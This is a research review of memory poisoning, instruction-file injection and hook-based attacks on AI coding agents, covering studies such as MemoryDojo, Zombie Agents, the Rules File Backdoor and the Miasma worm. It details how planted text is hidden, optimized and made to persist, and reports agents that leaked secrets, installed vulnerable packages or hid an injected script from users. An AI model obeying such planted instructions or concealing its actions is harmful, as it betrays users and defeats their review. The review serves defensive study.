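Models act on a loaded memory much more often when it is related to the session. When an agent-action memory was in the context window, the models acted on it in 60 to 89 percent of related sessions and 6 to 17 percent of unrelated ones. For behavior memories, the ranges were 42 to 85 percent and 0 to 6 percent. The user's request therefore acts as a trigger twice, first by causing the memory to be retrieved and then by making it look relevant to the model. Pulipaka and colleagues describe this as contextual assimilation, in which a planted memory works best when it resembles a preference or a work requirement, because the model can follow it and still appear to do what the user asked.

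Instructions to leak data were among the hardest to get into memory, but once stored, they were the ones the agents followed most often, in 44 to 67 percent of sessions depending on the model. Safety training may make models warier of such an instruction in a stranger's document than when they retrieve it from memory as a note about the user's workflow.

Models that did not follow a planted memory usually ignored it without warning the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 91 agent sessions and openly refused in one. The ignored entry stays in storage, where a more closely related request could trigger it later.

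### Putting the stages together

Pulipaka and colleagues report usage rates of 60 to 89 percent, but their two abstracts define the range differently. It is a share of successful injections in the conference version and of successful retrievals in the longer one. The second definition is the right one, according to the method section and the appendices, because the researchers assumed successful retrieval when they measured usage.

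An appendix gives end-to-end rates for five of the six models, following the same cases through all three steps. For GPT-5.4 and related agent tasks, 81 of 100 attempts got a memory into storage. The selecting model retrieved 73 of these, and the agent acted on 63:

0.81 × 0.901 × 0.863 = 0.63

Multiplying the headline rates instead (97.0, 98 and 83 percent) would give 79 percent. Most of the gap comes from the write rate, because the appendix follows one fixed attack that was stored less often than the one in the main results. For agent actions, Sonnet 4.6 stored only three memories in 100 attempts. All three led to the harmful action, for a final rate of 3 percent, but three cases are too few to say much about usage.

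For unrelated requests, the end-to-end rate was at most 1 percent for behavior and 5 percent for agent actions when the selecting model chose the memories. The rate for agent actions rose to at most 11 percent when every memory was in the context window. For similarity search with Gemini, the paper estimates a rate of up to 27.5 percent, which is probably too high. Gemini followed five of the 12 memories that the selecting model had picked as relevant, and the estimate applies that rate to every memory retrieved by similarity search. When all 66 stored memories were in its context window, Gemini followed about 11 percent of them. Using that rate instead would give an end-to-end rate of about 7 percent.

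### How memory design changes the result

The GhostWriter tests in *When Agents Remember Too Much* covered more kinds of memory, with 16 attack scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation, run against five memory designs and four inexpensive models. On average, the agents stored the attacker's content 98 percent of the time. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite content before saving it, didn't store all of it. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later retrieval averaged about 94 percent. Retrieval was lowest, at 57 percent, when the designs that rewrite content ran on weaker models, because clumsy rewriting made the memory match the user's request less closely.

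ExpeL followed the planted memories least often, 28 to 63 percent of the time depending on the model. It stores records of past tasks, which the model treats as examples of what worked before and gives less weight than facts about the user. But ExpeL is not safe in general, since it followed ordinary prompt injections 92 percent of the time, far more than any other design in the study.

These rates look much lower under harder conditions. Zang and colleagues reran several attacks in the same setup, where the planted text competed with 1,000 harmless memories, including the correct answers to the test questions. On Mem0 with LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, GhostWriter's planted text was stored 35 percent of the time, and the attack succeeded from start to finish 29 percent of the time. The corresponding rates for the attack by Pulipaka and colleagues were 34 and 31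 percent. Competition from correct memories probably explains part of the drop. But Zang and colleagues were comparing these attacks with their own, so they had less reason to make the other attacks work as well as possible.

### Attacks that renew themselves

Some agents carry a rolling history from session to session and drop the oldest part when it gets too long, so a planted text would normally disappear after a while. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this by planting an instruction to revisit the attacker's web page before each task. Each visit puts a fresh copy of the text into the history. In the paper's tests on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, the text was still present after more than 20 rounds, while ordinary injections vanished once the history filled up. The attack works only while the page stays online and the agent keeps following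 the instruction, so a single refusal late enough in the cycle could end it.

In the same attack on agents with similarity search, the attacker surrounds the instruction with sentences on many common topics, so that some copy will match almost any request. About 240 copies ended up in a database of 3,000 entries, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections, but this was after 300 rounds of tasks that led the agent to the attacker's page. *When Agents Remember Too Much* argues that few real agents would store the same text hundreds of times, and that removing duplicates would stop the attack.

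The attack's success depended more on what the agent saved than on either technique. It succeeded in about 77 percent of rounds when the agent saved its history word for word, about 12 percent when the agent saved only its own reflections on each task, and between 3 and 15 percent when the agent saved only a short lesson from the task. Yang and colleagues do not regard condensing the history as a defense, because the instructions that survive can turn into permanent rules. That warning is fair, but the drop from 77 to 12 percent is still large, and many agents already condense their history to save space.

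### Persistence and propagation

A planted memory can also spread without any instruction to copy itself. The *MemoryDojo* benchmark (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks this over 155 long sequences of sessions, called trajectories. The sessions in a trajectory share one memory, and each has its own task in office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack. In 93 trajectories, all tasks come from one of these areas. Another 31 mix the four areas, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of ordinary conversations.

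The attacker adds text once, to a single tool result and usually in the first session. Afterwards the agent works through its remaining tasks as usual. The goals include transferring ten dollars to a certain account and recommending a particular hotel. The researchers then measure:

- the write rate, which counts an entry even if only a fragment of the attacker's meaning survives
- the retrieval rate, as a share of all later sessions
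- the usage rate, as a share of all later sessions, whether or not the memory was retrieved
- the share of trajectories in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session

Persistence here means that a later session retrieves an entry that the original write created or changed. Propagation means that a later session retrieves an entry from a later write. For example, an agent reads a false note about invoices, forwards an invoice to the attacker, and saves a record of the completed task. The next search may return both the note and the record, which makes forwarding invoices look like established practice. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the text that it passes to the memory system after each session, so a note can spread to new entries only if it shows up in what the agent said or did, or in new tool results.

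The researchers also had a model optimize the attack text separately for each memory system, revising it after trial runs in a different simulated environment. The table shows results before and after optimization for trajectories within one area, with agents running GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Memory system | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Usage rate | Trajectories affected |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A-MEM: linked notes | 98.9% → 97.9% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
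| Graphiti: graph of facts | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta: core memory plus search | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0: extracted facts | 60.8% → 77.4% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
| Memora: facts linked to past sessions | 97.9% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

Four of the five systems differ little in how they write memories, but they do differ in how they retrieve them. Graphiti keeps the full text of each session but returns only short facts about how things relate to each other. In one banking run, it stored the attacker's text word for word, but the search results left it out. Memora may find a harmless fact and then also load the past session linked to it, which contains the attack.

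Letta's results show the effect of loading a memory every time, because it keeps a small core memory in the context window of every session and searches only the rest. After optimization, the attack affected about half the trajectories and 46.3 percent of all later sessions, so the agent in an affected trajectory followed the attack in nearly every later session. A-MEM, which has to find the entry again for each task, had more affected trajectories but fewer harmful sessions in each.

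Optimization strengthened the attack mainly by raising the rate at which the agent followed a memory it had retrieved. For Letta, that rate rose from 23.6 to 64.1 percent. Before optimization, agents with any of the five systems were more likely to obey the text in the session where they first read it than in a given later session. After optimization, the reverse was true for all five. Monitoring only the session in which the agent reads the suspicious document would therefore miss much of the harm.

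Optimization also made propagation more common. With A-MEM, it raised the share of sessions retrieving the attack that included at least one later copy from 40 percent to 63 percent. Deleting the original entry would not have removed the attack from those sessions. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make an instruction more credible. This is plausible, but an agent that follows an instruction also leaves more records of having done so, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

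### When memory fills up

Most of these tests start with an empty memory, which makes the attacker's text easy to find. In the last part of MemoryDojo, the memory takes in about 50 ordinary chat sessions before the agent works through the same mixed task sequences. The table compares the optimized attack without and with this history.

| Memory system | Retrieval rate | Usage rate | Trajectories affected |
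| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

Usage rates are lower than in the earlier table, even without the chat history, because most tasks now fall outside the area of the attacker's goal. For A-MEM, the agent followed the attack in 22.3 percent of tasks within that area and 3.5 percent of tasks outside it. Retrieval fell much less, from 82 to 66 percent. As in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the search loaded many unrelated memories that the model did not use.

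The chat history then weakened the attack on every system and stopped it entirely on Letta. Letta still stored the text in 96 percent of runs, but the text seldom reached the core memory, probably because the earlier conversations had already shaped what Letta kept there. This result is weaker evidence for Letta's safety than it seems, because the optimizer had tested its attack texts only on runs that began with an empty memory. An attacker who tested on a memory that already held chat history might do better.

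Memora's result needs some arithmetic. Its agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5.32 percent of later tasks, yet this happened at least once in 45.16 percent of trajectories. The 31 trajectories contain 680 tasks, which leaves an average of about 21 after the first session. If every task had the same independent chance and all trajectories were equally long, the share affected would be

1 − (1 − 0.0532)²¹ ≈ 0.68

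The trajectories actually range from 5 to 60 tasks. Short ones offer few chances for a harmful action, and the extra chances in long ones add less because each trajectory counts only once, however many harmful actions it contains. Calculating the expected share of trajectories with a harmful action separately for each length and averaging the results lowers it to 59 percent.

The remaining gap, from 59 to 45 percent, comes from harmful sessions clustering in the same runs. The researchers ran each trajectory with four different goals, for a total of 124 runs. About 138 harmful sessions fell within 56 of these runs, or 2.5 per affected run. Some clustering is expected because a bank-transfer instruction mostly takes effect in banking tasks, and trajectories contain different numbers of those. A clearly worded entry can also work repeatedly, while a fragment may never work. The trajectory figure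 is more relevant for someone who uses an agent every day, because a one-in-twenty chance per task affected almost half the runs over a few weeks of work.

### Recommendation poisoning in the wild

Companies have already started planting memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that open an AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Because the text arrives in the user's own input field, the assistant has less reason to distrust it than it would a sentence hidden in a document. The trigger is any later question about the kind of product the company sells.

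Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and none were known criminals. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools whose sellers advertise them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

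The count covers different prompts, so it measures attempts. It does not include how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft notes that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors in Copilot. The laboratory results suggest that such attempts can work when the memory is saved. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, commercial goals were among the easiest to store, and memories promoting a product or brand influenced 41.5 percent of later conversations on average, the highest rate of any type of behavior goal.

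## Instruction files that agents read at the start of a session

An instruction file usually reaches the model whatever the user asks, unlike a memory that the agent sees only if a search retrieves it. Developers also write these files for agents to obey, so a sentence that an attacker adds appears among rules the agent is supposed to follow.

### How harnesses find and load the files

At the start of a session, Claude Code looks for a CLAUDE.md file in the current directory and in every directory above it. It joins the files into one text, outermost directory first, so the most local instructions come last. According to Anthropic, no file overrides another, and Claude may follow either one if two conflict. If Claude Code finds no CLAUDE.md in these directories, it reads AGENTS.md instead. A file can import other files, which load with it and can import more, up to four steps deep. The first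 time a project's instruction file imports something from outside the working directory, Claude Code asks the user for approval, since somebody else may have committed the import.

Suppose a developer starts Claude Code at the top of a repository that has a folder for billing code. A CLAUDE.md file in that folder doesn't load into the context window until Claude reads or edits another file there. Text that an attacker plants in the CLAUDE.md file therefore has a delayed trigger, and it has no effect on sessions that never touch billing. A rules file can have an even narrower trigger. If it names a pattern, such as all test files, it loads only when Claude works on a matching file.

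An instruction file may also include a plain-language instruction to read another document. The harness does not act on this instruction, so the document enters the context window only if the model opens it.

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven coding harnesses as of July 2026. Many follow the same pattern as Claude Code, with other file names and other rules about which file wins:

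| Harness | Loaded at the start | Loaded during work |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md from the current directory and all directories above it | Files in a subdirectory, once the agent touches it |
| Codex CLI | AGENTS.md from the project's top directory down to the current one, joined together | – |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md from the user, from extensions and from the project | Files in a subdirectory, added to tool output |
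| Mistral Vibe | AGENTS.md from the user and the project | Nested AGENTS.md, when the agent reads a file beneath it |
| HERMES | The first it finds of its own format, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules | Files in a subdirectory, added to tool output |
| OpenCode | The first it finds of AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and CONTEXT.md, plus files from web addresses | Nested AGENTS.md, when the agent reads a file beneath it |
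| OpenHands | AGENTS.md and .cursorrules | Nested AGENTS.md, as rules for that directory |

Several harnesses read each other's formats, so an attacker who plants one AGENTS.md file can reach users of most of these agents without knowing which agent each user runs.

The harnesses differ more in how far they trust the files. OpenHands marks text from the repository as untrusted when it passes it to the model. HERMES scans each instruction file for injection patterns and blocks the whole file if it finds one. In Gemini CLI, loading depends on whether the user has marked the folder as trusted. Pi, a deliberately minimal harness, requires similar trust before it loads a project's extensions or skills, but it loads instruction files either way. Its documentation says it can't protect against prompt injection through those files. Barbaste and colleagues described how the harnesses work but did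 not test whether any of these measures stops an attack.

### An early demonstration with invisible text

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack that the company Pillar Security named the "Rules File Backdoor". Despite the name, the attack is a stored injection and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers used invisible Unicode characters to hide instructions in a rules file for Cursor. A person who opens the file sees only harmless advice, but the model also receives the hidden text. When the researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, it added a script from a site under the attacker's control. It did not mention the script in its reply because the hidden text included an instruction not to. The same attack worked in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

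Cursor replied that users were responsible for the risk, and GitHub replied that users have to review what Copilot suggests. But a reviewer would have had trouble spotting the problem in the rules file, because GitHub's page for approving changes did not display the hidden characters. On May 1, 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. Karliner demonstrates that the attack can work but gives no success rate.

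Attackers can also hide text in HTML comments, which GitHub leaves out of the page it displays. Claude Code removes most of these comments from CLAUDE.md before the text reaches the model. Anthropic recommends using them for notes to human maintainers, since the removed comments take up no space in the context window. Removing them also blocks instructions that attackers have hidden there, but the comments still reach the model if Claude opens the file with its reading tool.

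### Three attacks on four models

To measure how often agents follow planted text, Gadgil and colleagues built a workspace for a fictional software engineer. It contains a small Python library, notes on coding preferences and personal finances, and general rules for the assistant. The harness loads the instruction files, and these tell the agent to read the notes and the general rules. The researchers planted one of three texts:

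- In an instruction file, a rule that every new Python file must contain code that prints the user's private SSH key, a secret used to log in to other computers. The text presents this as part of a license audit.
- In the notes on coding preferences, a requirement to install an old version of the package PyYAML that has known vulnerabilities.
- In the general rules, an order to recommend a certain credit card in answer to any question about finance.

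The user then made an ordinary request, for a pathfinding algorithm in the first two cases and for advice on everyday spending in the third. The table shows the usage rate, which here is the share of ten sessions in which the agent followed the planted text.

| Model | Print the secret key | Install the old package | Recommend the card |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
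| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Every model followed at least one of the three instructions. Opus never wrote the code that prints the key and never recommended the card, but it installed the old package in nine of ten sessions. In the tenth, it pointed out the known vulnerabilities and refused. Real projects often ask for a particular version of a package, so this request gives a model little reason for suspicion. GPT-5.2's rate for the same attack was zero because it accepted the requirement but left the user to run the installation, so the rate is not evidence of caution.

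The design does not show which kind of file is the most dangerous, because each goal appears in only one file. The columns therefore differ in both the attacker's goal and the location of the text, and Gadgil and colleagues warn against comparing them. The stronger models may have refused to print the key because the request was so blatant or because of something about the instruction file, although the first seems much more likely. The results do show that a file the model has to choose to read can work nearly as well for an attacker as one that loads automatically. Opus must have opened the coding notes in at least nine of ten sessions, presumably because it was following the instruction file.

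Ten trials also give only imprecise estimates. A model that printed the key in a quarter of all sessions would still have about a 6 percent chance of never printing it in ten sessions. Haiku printed the key in 80 percent of trials in this series and 60 percent in another series under the same conditions.

### Repeating an attack

That other series tested what happens when the planted text stays in place. The agent wrote the pathfinding algorithm in the first session, gave an overview of the project in the second, and wrote a related algorithm in the third. Haiku added the code that prints the key in 60 percent of first sessions and 100 percent of third sessions. Gadgil and colleagues explain that the first session had left the harmful code in the project, and that Haiku was less suspicious once it saw the code in an existing file.

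This explanation is plausible but can cover only part of the result. Haiku had copied the code in six of the ten first sessions, so in the other four the third session found no earlier copy from that task and still added the code. Chance may have helped. Across the two series, Haiku printed the key in 14 of 20 first sessions, or 70 percent, and at that rate ten successes in a row have a probability of

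0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

When the third session followed a different attack, Haiku printed the key only 60 or 30 percent of the time. Coming later therefore does not by itself make a session more vulnerable, which supports the idea that repeating the same attack matters.

For the old package, usage rates fell from 80 to 10 percent for both Haiku and GPT-5.5, but neither agent had become more careful. Gadgil and colleagues found that Haiku saw the package was already installed and did not reinstall it, and GPT-5.5 did the same. Someone who measured only the last session would have concluded that the attack had nearly stopped working, when it had already succeeded.

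### Refusing an instruction without removing it

Opus refused two of the three attacks every time, but the planted text remained at the end of 29 of 30 sequences. It remained in 26 with Haiku, 22 with GPT-5.5 and 15 with GPT-5.2. The two GPT models deleted the rule about the secret key much more often than Opus or Haiku did, GPT-5.2 in all ten sequences and GPT-5.5 in eight.

Opus usually told the user that the credit card rule looked like an injection, recommended deleting it, and asked whether it should. This is reasonable, since an agent should not rewrite a user's files on its own judgment. But the test moved on to the next task without answering, as a busy user might, so the rule remained for any later session, including one with a weaker model. Gadgil and colleagues give the example of a user who switches to a cheaper model when close to a usage limit. If Opus refuses to follow the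 rule about the key and the user then switches to Haiku, the attack may well succeed.

A blatant attack can also make a model resist a subtler one that follows it. Opus installed the package in 70 percent of sessions when the researchers planted the package requirement first, but in none when they planted it after the rule about the key. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 50 percent to zero. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the first attack made the models suspicious. Only the files carry over between sessions, so whatever made the models suspicious must have been in the files. Opus had left the rule about the key in place every time, and probably read it in the same session as the package requirement. After the credit card rule, however, Opus still installed the package in 70 percent of sessions.

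### Advice to write insecure code

An attacker may want an agent to write code that works but has a security hole. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested whether instruction files can make newer models do this. They took 36 tasks from real C and C++ projects, three for each of 12 types of weakness. In each task, the agent has to fill in a missing piece of code. For each type of weakness, they wrote two instruction files that describe the usual safety checks as bad engineering. In the mild version, they argued that internal code should trust the data it receives because another component has already checked it. In the forceful version, they demanded the same thing and added that passing the tests is the only measure of correct code.

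The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two open-weight models, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent did each task once without an instruction file, once with the mild version and once with the forceful one. A completion counted as secure if it compiled and did not crash on an input known to crash the faulty program.

Changes in the share of secure completions ranged from a drop of 8 percentage points (three of 36 tasks) to a rise of 6, and four of the six changes were increases. The direction differed between agents and between versions, so the forceful file was not consistently worse than the mild one.

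These numbers can't establish that the files had an effect, because an agent that gets the same task twice may write different code each time. If a completion is secure without the file and insecure with it, the file may be the cause, or the agent may have written an insecure version on that run anyway. Only repeated runs of the same task can separate the two. Santos de Moura and colleagues state that a change of fewer than six tasks can't be told from chance, and a simple calculation gives the same limit. Suppose that five tasks changed and all became insecure. If each change were as likely to go one way as the other, all five would still agree in direction with probability

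2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06

For six tasks the probability is 0.03, which is below the usual limit of 0.05. The study therefore could not confirm an effect of up to five tasks, or 14 points, on a single agent, though an effect of that size would be useful to an attacker.

The combined results say somewhat more. There are 204 pairs of completions with and without a file, and in 30 of them only one of the two was secure. It was the one without the file in 15 pairs and the one with it in the other 15. As a rough estimate, chance could hide an average effect of

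1.96 × √30 / 204 ≈ 0.05

or 5 points in either direction. The margin is nearer 7 points if one allows for the fact that both versions share the same baseline runs. An average effect of 20 points is therefore very unlikely for these files and tasks. A smaller one remains possible, as does a file that harms one agent and happens to help another.

### Why the results differ

The usage rates of up to 100 percent in the synthetic workspace are compatible with the near absence of an effect on C code. Gadgil and colleagues asked for specific actions, such as installing one package, and counted how often the agent took them. The files in the C study give general advice that the agent has to apply to unfamiliar code, and an agent can accept the advice and still write a check where the code plainly needs one. The studies also used different models, so better training may explain some of the gap.

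The wording of the planted text matters too. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted text in a rules file to make agents replace a well-known Python package with one that the attacker controls. An attacker could publish the file on a site where developers share them, and publish the package under a name similar to the real one. The researchers counted only tasks in which the agent chose the right package when the file was clean. A simple hand-written injection made agents import the wrong package in 15 percent of these tasks. The researchers suggest that a short command gets lost in a long rules file, among legitimate rules and tool descriptions. The average rate rose to 79 percent after they had a language model rewrite the text repeatedly, using trial runs on a local imitation of the agent. Of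 the tasks where the code had also run successfully with the clean file, 68 percent now produced code that ran and called the attacker's package.

The results cover only OpenHands with five open-weight models of 7 to 31 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The main tests also assume that the attacker tunes the text on the same harness and model that the victim uses. But the results show that a weak result for one hand-written text is little evidence of what a better text would do. The files in the C study were drafted by a model and revised by hand, without a comparable search.

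The closest evidence on the strongest current models comes from attacks placed outside instruction files. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* replayed the 43 attacks it had found in GitHub issues, pull requests and comments against five models, including Claude Opus 5.5. One small, fast model carried out 19 percent of the attacks, and the other four carried out none. After the researchers removed the HTML comments, the small model also carried out none. This is encouraging, but the attackers wrote these texts for whatever agent might read them, and a stranger's comment has less authority than a project's own instruction file. The newest Claude model tested in studies that did plant text in instruction files is Sonnet 5.5.

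### What agents tell the user about the file

A developer who learns that an instruction file shaped the code can check the file. In the C study, Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one case, it produced insecure code but told the user that it had left out additional safety checks because CLAUDE.md called for this. It also warned that a malformed input could still cause an error.

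OpenCode's two models rarely named the file in the final message but named it far more often in their reasoning, which few developers read. DeepSeek's reasoning described the forceful version as an attack in a third of sessions and the mild version in none. Across all agents and versions, the reasoning described the file as an attack in 18 sessions, and the final message mentioned the file in only four of them.

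Recognizing the attack did not reliably make the code secure. In one session DeepSeek called the file "an adversarial instruction trying to make me write unsafe code" and decided to ignore it. It then wrote insecure code, although it had written secure code without the file. Across the 18 sessions, the code went from secure without the file to insecure with it in three cases, and from insecure to secure in two. With so few cases and one run each, these changes may be ordinary variation. Still, an agent's statement that it ignored a suspicious file is no substitute for testing the code.

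The rate of two thirds for Claude Code probably depends on the file's wording. In Pillar's demonstration, the hidden text included an instruction to keep silent, and the agent complied. Santos de Moura and colleagues wrote their files to look like engineering guidance and avoided words such as "security" and "attack". Adding an instruction to keep silent to these files might lower the rate, or it might make the agent more suspicious, but the study does not test this.

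### How the user's task and wording matter

Whether the same planted content causes harm can depend on what the user asks for in a session. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed malicious code in 20 real repositories and varied the user's request. The code was in build and test files rather than instruction files, but the user's request plays the same role in both. Across 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, they counted an attack as successful if a secret from the test machine reached a server that stood in for the attacker's.

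| Task | Attacks that succeeded | Place of the malicious code |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | Test file |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | Build configuration |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | Test file |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | Test file |

When the malicious code was in the same kind of file, running the tests was more than five times as dangerous as fixing a bug. The main reason is probably that an agent running the whole test suite executes every test file, while an agent fixing a bug may run only a few tests and skip the malicious one.

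The comparison between testing and installing is less clean because the code's location changes along with the task, but it is still informative about how agents read files. When agents had read the malicious file, they warned the user in 36 percent of cases during installation but in only 11 percent during a test run. In one project, the agent noticed a suspicious script while installing the software and stopped. When its task was to run the tests in the same project, it read a malicious test file, treated it as part of the test setup and continued.

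The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests lowered the attack success rate from about 24 to 19 percent. Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations. Their data better support the explanation that the agent does less work and stops before it reaches the malicious code. Warnings did not become more common with short requests, and in the case they describe in detail, the agent ran two test commands instead of six. The other explanation is that a vague request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and discover the bad file. With requests full of typos, attacks succeeded slightly more often and warnings were less common, but the difference in success was too small to rule out chance.

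Some runs also gave the agent explicit security rules, such as confirming with the user before any network request. These rules led to more warnings but did not significantly reduce the share of attacks that succeeded. Zhu and colleagues found that the warning often came after the malicious code had run. A developer who adds a line about security to an instruction file may therefore learn about more attacks without preventing many of them.

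## Settings, hooks and plugins that run code

A malicious sentence in an instruction file has no effect unless the model follows it, but the harness runs a hook regardless of what the model decides. A hook set for the start of a session runs before the user has typed anything or the model has received any text, so the model cannot refuse it.

Hooks are useful for tasks that a team may not want to leave to the model's judgment. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) lists ordinary uses such as formatting code after each edit or blocking changes to production files. The danger comes from hooks that arrive with somebody else's repository.

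### From opening a folder to running a hook

Downloading a repository does not run its hooks. According to SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code*, Claude Code and Gemini CLI display a trust prompt the first time a developer starts them in a new folder, and they run the folder's hooks only if the developer accepts. A session-start hook then runs immediately, and again in every later session without another prompt. Since version 2.1.0, Claude Code has run these hooks without printing anything. VS Code has a similar prompt for tasks that start when a folder opens.

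The developer's initial decision to trust a project therefore also covers files that arrive later. If a developer trusted a project in March and downloads a colleague's changes in June, including a new hook, Claude Code runs the hook at the next session without asking again. Gemini CLI is stricter and warns the user when a hook's command changes. Claude Code also skips the trust check in headless mode, in which a script starts the agent and nobody is there to answer.

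The developer may not learn much from the prompt either. When Donenfeld and Vanunu tested Claude Code in 2025, the prompt mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They took this to mean that it would ask before each command, as it did for commands the model proposed. When they clicked yes, a harmless test hook immediately opened the calculator. Anthropic introduced a clearer warning in August 2025, which helps a careful reader, but one answer still approves every hook in the folder.

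### The Miasma campaign

In June 2026, attackers used hooks in a large campaign involving Miasma, a worm that steals credentials from developers' machines. If Miasma finds a GitHub token with write access, it copies itself into every repository the token can reach.

SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) examines the commit that the worm made to mantine-datatable, a JavaScript project. The commit message described an update of dependencies, but the commit changed none. It touched six files. One held the malicious program, about 4.3 megabytes in size, and each of the other five started that program from a different tool:

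| File | Tool | What starts the program | What can stop it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| .claude/settings.json | Claude Code | A new session | The trust prompt, once |
| .gemini/settings.json | Gemini CLI | A new session | The trust prompt, and a warning if the command changes |
| .cursor/rules/setup.mdc | Cursor | The model follows a rule that loads in every conversation | The model may refuse |
| .vscode/tasks.json | VS Code | Opening the folder | The trust prompt |
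| package.json | npm, which manages JavaScript packages | Running the project's tests | Nothing |

Claude Code received the command as a hook, while Cursor received it as a sentence describing the program as a necessary setup step. A cautious model could have protected a Cursor user, but not a Claude Code user who had accepted the trust prompt. The changed test command showed no prompt, and it would have started the program whether an agent or a person ran the tests.

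SafeDep warned in its first report that the program would run with no further interaction once a developer opened the folder in VS Code or started Claude Code there. It corrected this in a later article, since both tools first ask the developer whether to trust a new folder.

The worm pushed the same commit to five of the maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds. A GitHub search found the hooks in 123 repositories, which is a minimum because the search covers only each repository's default branch. SafeDep checked the same 123 repositories on June 11, six days after publishing the list, and reported the results in a follow-up, *Miasma Worm*. Of the 107 repositories still publicly visible, 86 (80 percent) were still infected and 21 were clean. The other 16 were no longer publicly visible.

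The worm had planted its files on several branches, in commits with old dates and the maintainers' names, but many owners had cleaned only the default branch. An ordinary download puts only the default branch's files into the folder, so a hook on another branch has no effect until somebody switches to that branch. SafeDep's warning that anyone who downloads and opens one of these repositories will run the program therefore doesn't hold for those with a clean default branch, though hooks on their other branches can still take effect months later.

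GitHub's logs showed that the attacker had reached mantine-datatable with a stolen token created in January. The maintainer had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both of his laptops in May, but he had not revoked the underlying authorization, so the January token still worked in June.

Microsoft was the best-known victim. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, describes a commit that an attacker pushed to Microsoft's Azure/durabletask repository through a contributor's compromised account. The commit added the malicious program and four of the five launchers, omitting the changed test command. The attacker backdated the commit to 2020 and described a code change it did not contain.

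GitHub then disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* treats all 73 as compromised, but 73 is only the number that GitHub disabled. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* called the link between the shutdown and the worm circumstantial at the time. SafeDep names two Microsoft repositories that contained the planted files, and both were clean by June 11.

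The campaign shows that attackers use hooks in practice, but the repository counts do not show how many developers ran the program through an agent. The worm was also spreading through 57 malicious npm packages, so the stolen data could have come from either route. SafeDep thinks the mantine-datatable maintainer most likely lost his token to a compromised package rather than to a hook.

### Malware that edits agent files

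Malware already running on a developer's machine can add hooks without touching a repository. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) reports that Miasma and the related worm Mini Shai-Hulud search the home directory for the settings of AI coding tools and add a session-start hook. They keep the existing hooks, so the developer's setup still works and shows no sign of a change. A hook in a user's own settings can affect every project, and uninstalling the malicious package does not remove the hook.

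In August 2026, another attack combined malicious npm packages with hooks in a source repository and tasks that ran when someone opened its folder. SafeDep's *keyv and cacheable npm compromise* notes that each tool's settings pointed to a script in the other tool's directory, which makes the connection easy to miss in a quick review. A scanner that checks only a project's dependencies can't detect such a hook.

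TrapDoor, a campaign from May 2026, planted text for models to read. The security company Socket first saw it on May 22, according to The Hacker News (2026), and reported that it targeted developers working on cryptocurrency and AI. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) dates the start to May 19. Both accounts report about 34 malicious packages in 384 versions across the JavaScript, Python and Rust package registries.

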